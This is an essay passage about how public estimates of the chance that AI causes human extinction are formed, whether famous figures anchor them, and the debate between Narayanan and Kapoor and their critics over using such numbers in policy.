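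### What anchoring would look like

People can give similar estimates because they have seen the same published figures or because they know the same facts, and these two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | If published figures act as anchors | If people respond to shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Answers gather at famous numbers, even odd ones such as 0.38% | Published numbers have no special attraction |
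| AI changes, famous figures don't | Answers stay much the same | Answers move |
| A figure becomes famous, nothing else changes | Answers move toward it | Answers stay put, unless people treat the speaker's opinion as evidence |

Estimates do cluster at the famous numbers, but those numbers are also round, so rounding could explain the clusters as well as anchoring could. One online list of public figures' estimates had 39 names by November 2026, and 10% appeared for 11 of them, either as the estimate or as one end of a range. Between 1% and 99%, the only number on the list that isn't a multiple of five is the 12% from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. A cluster at an unrounded number, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, would be better evidence of anchoring.

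The evidence fits the second prediction better. The researchers' median stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, while AI improved enormously and researchers came to expect machines to outperform humans sooner. But few machine-learning researchers are likely to have read a five-page report on a conference in Oxford. The median was also 5% among those who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and they were probably the least familiar with famous estimates. Rounding is again a simpler explanation, because when people answer in round numbers, the median can stay at 5% while many individual answers change. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome did fall between 2022 and 2023.

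Safety researchers know the published figures better, so anchoring should be easier to find among them. In an August 2020 survey, five months after Ord's book appeared, their median estimate was 10%, the same as his. A similar survey in May 2021 had a median of 20% on one of its questions, so if Ord's figure had anchored the earlier estimates, it had stopped doing so by then. Commenters on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which reported the 2021 survey, discussed whether an earlier online debate had anchored the respondents, or whether knowing that the survey's author was worried had raised their answers. One doubted that such influences could be strong enough to explain the results.

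The XPT's background material included Ord's 10% estimate and a similar figure from Carlsmith. One participant, who had put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others saw these figures as the extreme "doomer" position and were reluctant to go higher. If so, estimates should have clustered at or just below 10%. But a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The published figures may still have shifted everyone's estimates toward them. A fourfold increase, as in the experiment on causes of death, could have raised the experts' median from 0.75% to 3%, and the results don't rule that out.

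Well-known estimates can also affect which answers seem respectable. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, remarks that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles. Someone in those circles could feel moderate giving an estimate of 15%.

### After the publicity

Researchers could have tested the third prediction in September 2026, when one number suddenly reached an enormous audience. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) describes how the viral post led him to look up a table of estimates, where he found Amodei's 10–25%. Many other people presumably did the same. But pollsters asked whether people were worried or believed the warnings, and did not ask the same people for a probability before and after the number spread.

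Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret, because giving weight to the opinions of people one respects is a reasonable way to learn. Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, had always worried more about climate change than AI, but knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him. He began studying AI properly after another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to advise a new institute for AI safety. Anchoring differs from this kind of learning because it also occurs with numbers that carry no information, such as one from a wheel of fortune.

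No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see or not see a famous p(doom), though one would be cheap to run. One group would read that a leading AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and a second would read the same sentence with 0.4%. A third would see the number 10 in an unrelated setting, such as a phone's battery level, and a fourth would see no number. Everyone would then give their own estimate. The gap between the first two groups would reflect both anchoring and trust in the researcher, while the gap between the third and fourth would measure the effect of an irrelevant 10. Asking everyone about nuclear war as well would help separate anchoring from trust, since a researcher's opinion about AI is no reason to change an estimate of nuclear risk.

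Published estimates may anchor AI forecasters as well as people. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI disasters. The systems put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. If they are language models, their training text probably included the famous estimates, so their agreement with human experts would not independently confirm the experts' views.

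### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should set these estimates aside. They start from the political principle that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly because of a 10% risk, it must be able to explain where the 10% came from. They think all three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic fail for AI.

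One way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction is induction from past cases. People have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The second method is to deduce a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one occurs. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop.

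That leaves subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster can judge very small risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other reports 1% whenever it is lower than that. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but only about one question in a hundred is affected, and luck on the other 99 hides the error. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule.

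Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck on the other 99 would affect both equally and cancel out. By a rough calculation, 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, or 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. A test with 1,000 rare events would be laborious but possible. It could identify people who exaggerate small risks in general, although skill at estimating the risk of lightning deaths might not carry over to AI.

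Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how published estimates affect later ones. If a future tournament uses reciprocal scoring, the XPT medians would give forecasters an obvious starting point. Their estimates could then converge without anyone having learned anything, which would look like growing agreement.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes a related complaint about public statements. Gold argues that when Anthropic's head of alignment science puts the risk at 10%, most people assume this is an expert estimate like an epidemiologist's forecast of an outbreak, but epidemiologists have earlier outbreaks to study. Gold wants researchers to keep warning people and explaining how things could go wrong, without giving a number.

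Harford's objection applies even to accurate numbers. He retells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to what kinds of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast could have left the company unprepared for laptops. A correct p(doom) would likewise not show a government which danger to prepare for.

### The case for giving a number anyway

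Defenders of numerical estimates point out that people who refuse to give one still describe the risk in words, which makes disagreements harder to see. Marks's statement that AI "could" cause extinction is compatible with any probability from one in a million to near certainty. Altman has said that the chance is above zero but that he has never known how to put an exact number on it, which is compatible with almost any estimate.

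One defender, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, imagines two people who disagree about AI but would both become more worried if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, gives the attack a 1% chance, and would move to one in 1,000 if it happened. The second puts the chance of extinction at 10%, gives the attack an 80% chance, and would move only to 10.2%. From these numbers, we can see that the attack would shock the first person but would be roughly what the second expected.

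They also reveal a mistake that the defender seems to have missed. A 1% chance of moving to one in 1,000 already amounts to a risk of

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the first person's stated estimate. That person's beliefs contradict one another, and nobody could have noticed if they had only called extinction "very unlikely". This is probably the best argument for using numbers when the evidence is thin. They can't make a guess accurate, but they let other people check whether it is consistent.

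The same defender values estimates that many people update together. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still publishing pieces that called an invasion unlikely. Russia invaded on February 24. The example is less helpful for extinction estimates, because forecasters in 2022 had new evidence every day and learned within weeks whether they were right.

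The defenders' second argument is that governments must still judge the risk even if they reject the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high.

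Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this objection in a note, where they argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a serious political principle, and it explains why they examine reasons for overestimating the risk more closely than reasons for underestimating it. But it can't fully replace an estimate, because a government that waits for better evidence is assuming that the danger is small or distant enough for waiting to be safe.

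Another reader raised a problem for both sides. Policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and they can't learn that from a single p(doom). If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction might be close to zero because everyone expected engineers to deflect it, but deflecting it would still be necessary. Someone whose p(doom) is 5% might think a treaty would reduce it to 1%, or only to 4.9%. Asking for two estimates, one with the treaty and one without, would at least address the decision a government has to make.

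Such estimates can still mislead when the stakes are this high. Gowers, explaining why he joined Tsimerman's project, mentions that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average. If the true reduction were 0.0001%, it would save about 8,000. Nobody can currently tell these two cases apart, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes any chance that God exists decisive, however small.

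### Better ways to publish an estimate

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain clearly the method and evidence behind each forecast, and they praise the XPT for doing so. They dismiss surveys that merely average researchers' answers, but they don't want forecasters to stop publishing.

The easiest improvement is to state a definition. Hubinger's post named an outcome and a time limit, but Axios summarised the warnings as about "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline, not Hubinger's. A date such as "by September 2036" would be harder to misreport than "within the next decade".

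A range shows that an estimate is uncertain, but readers also need to know what the range means. Emmett Shear, who was briefly head of OpenAI in 2023, said that his estimate moved between 5% and 50%. Holden Karnofsky used 10–90% to mark the limits beyond which he thought other people were overconfident, in a scenario where powerful AI arrives very soon. Anyone deciding how to act on a range still needs a single number. Someone who thinks that 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be right should act as if the chance were about 5%.

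Asking for the same estimate in several formats would help most with small probabilities. A respondent who writes 2% and later "1 in 30 million" could compare the two answers and decide which one they meant, or admit that they have no number in mind. Researchers could publish both answers side by side.

Respondents could also say which published estimates they had seen and how much they had relied on them. Otherwise, a reader who knows only one of Hinton's two figures, the 10–20%, may average it with other experts' estimates, some of which Hinton had already taken into account, and so count the same opinions twice.
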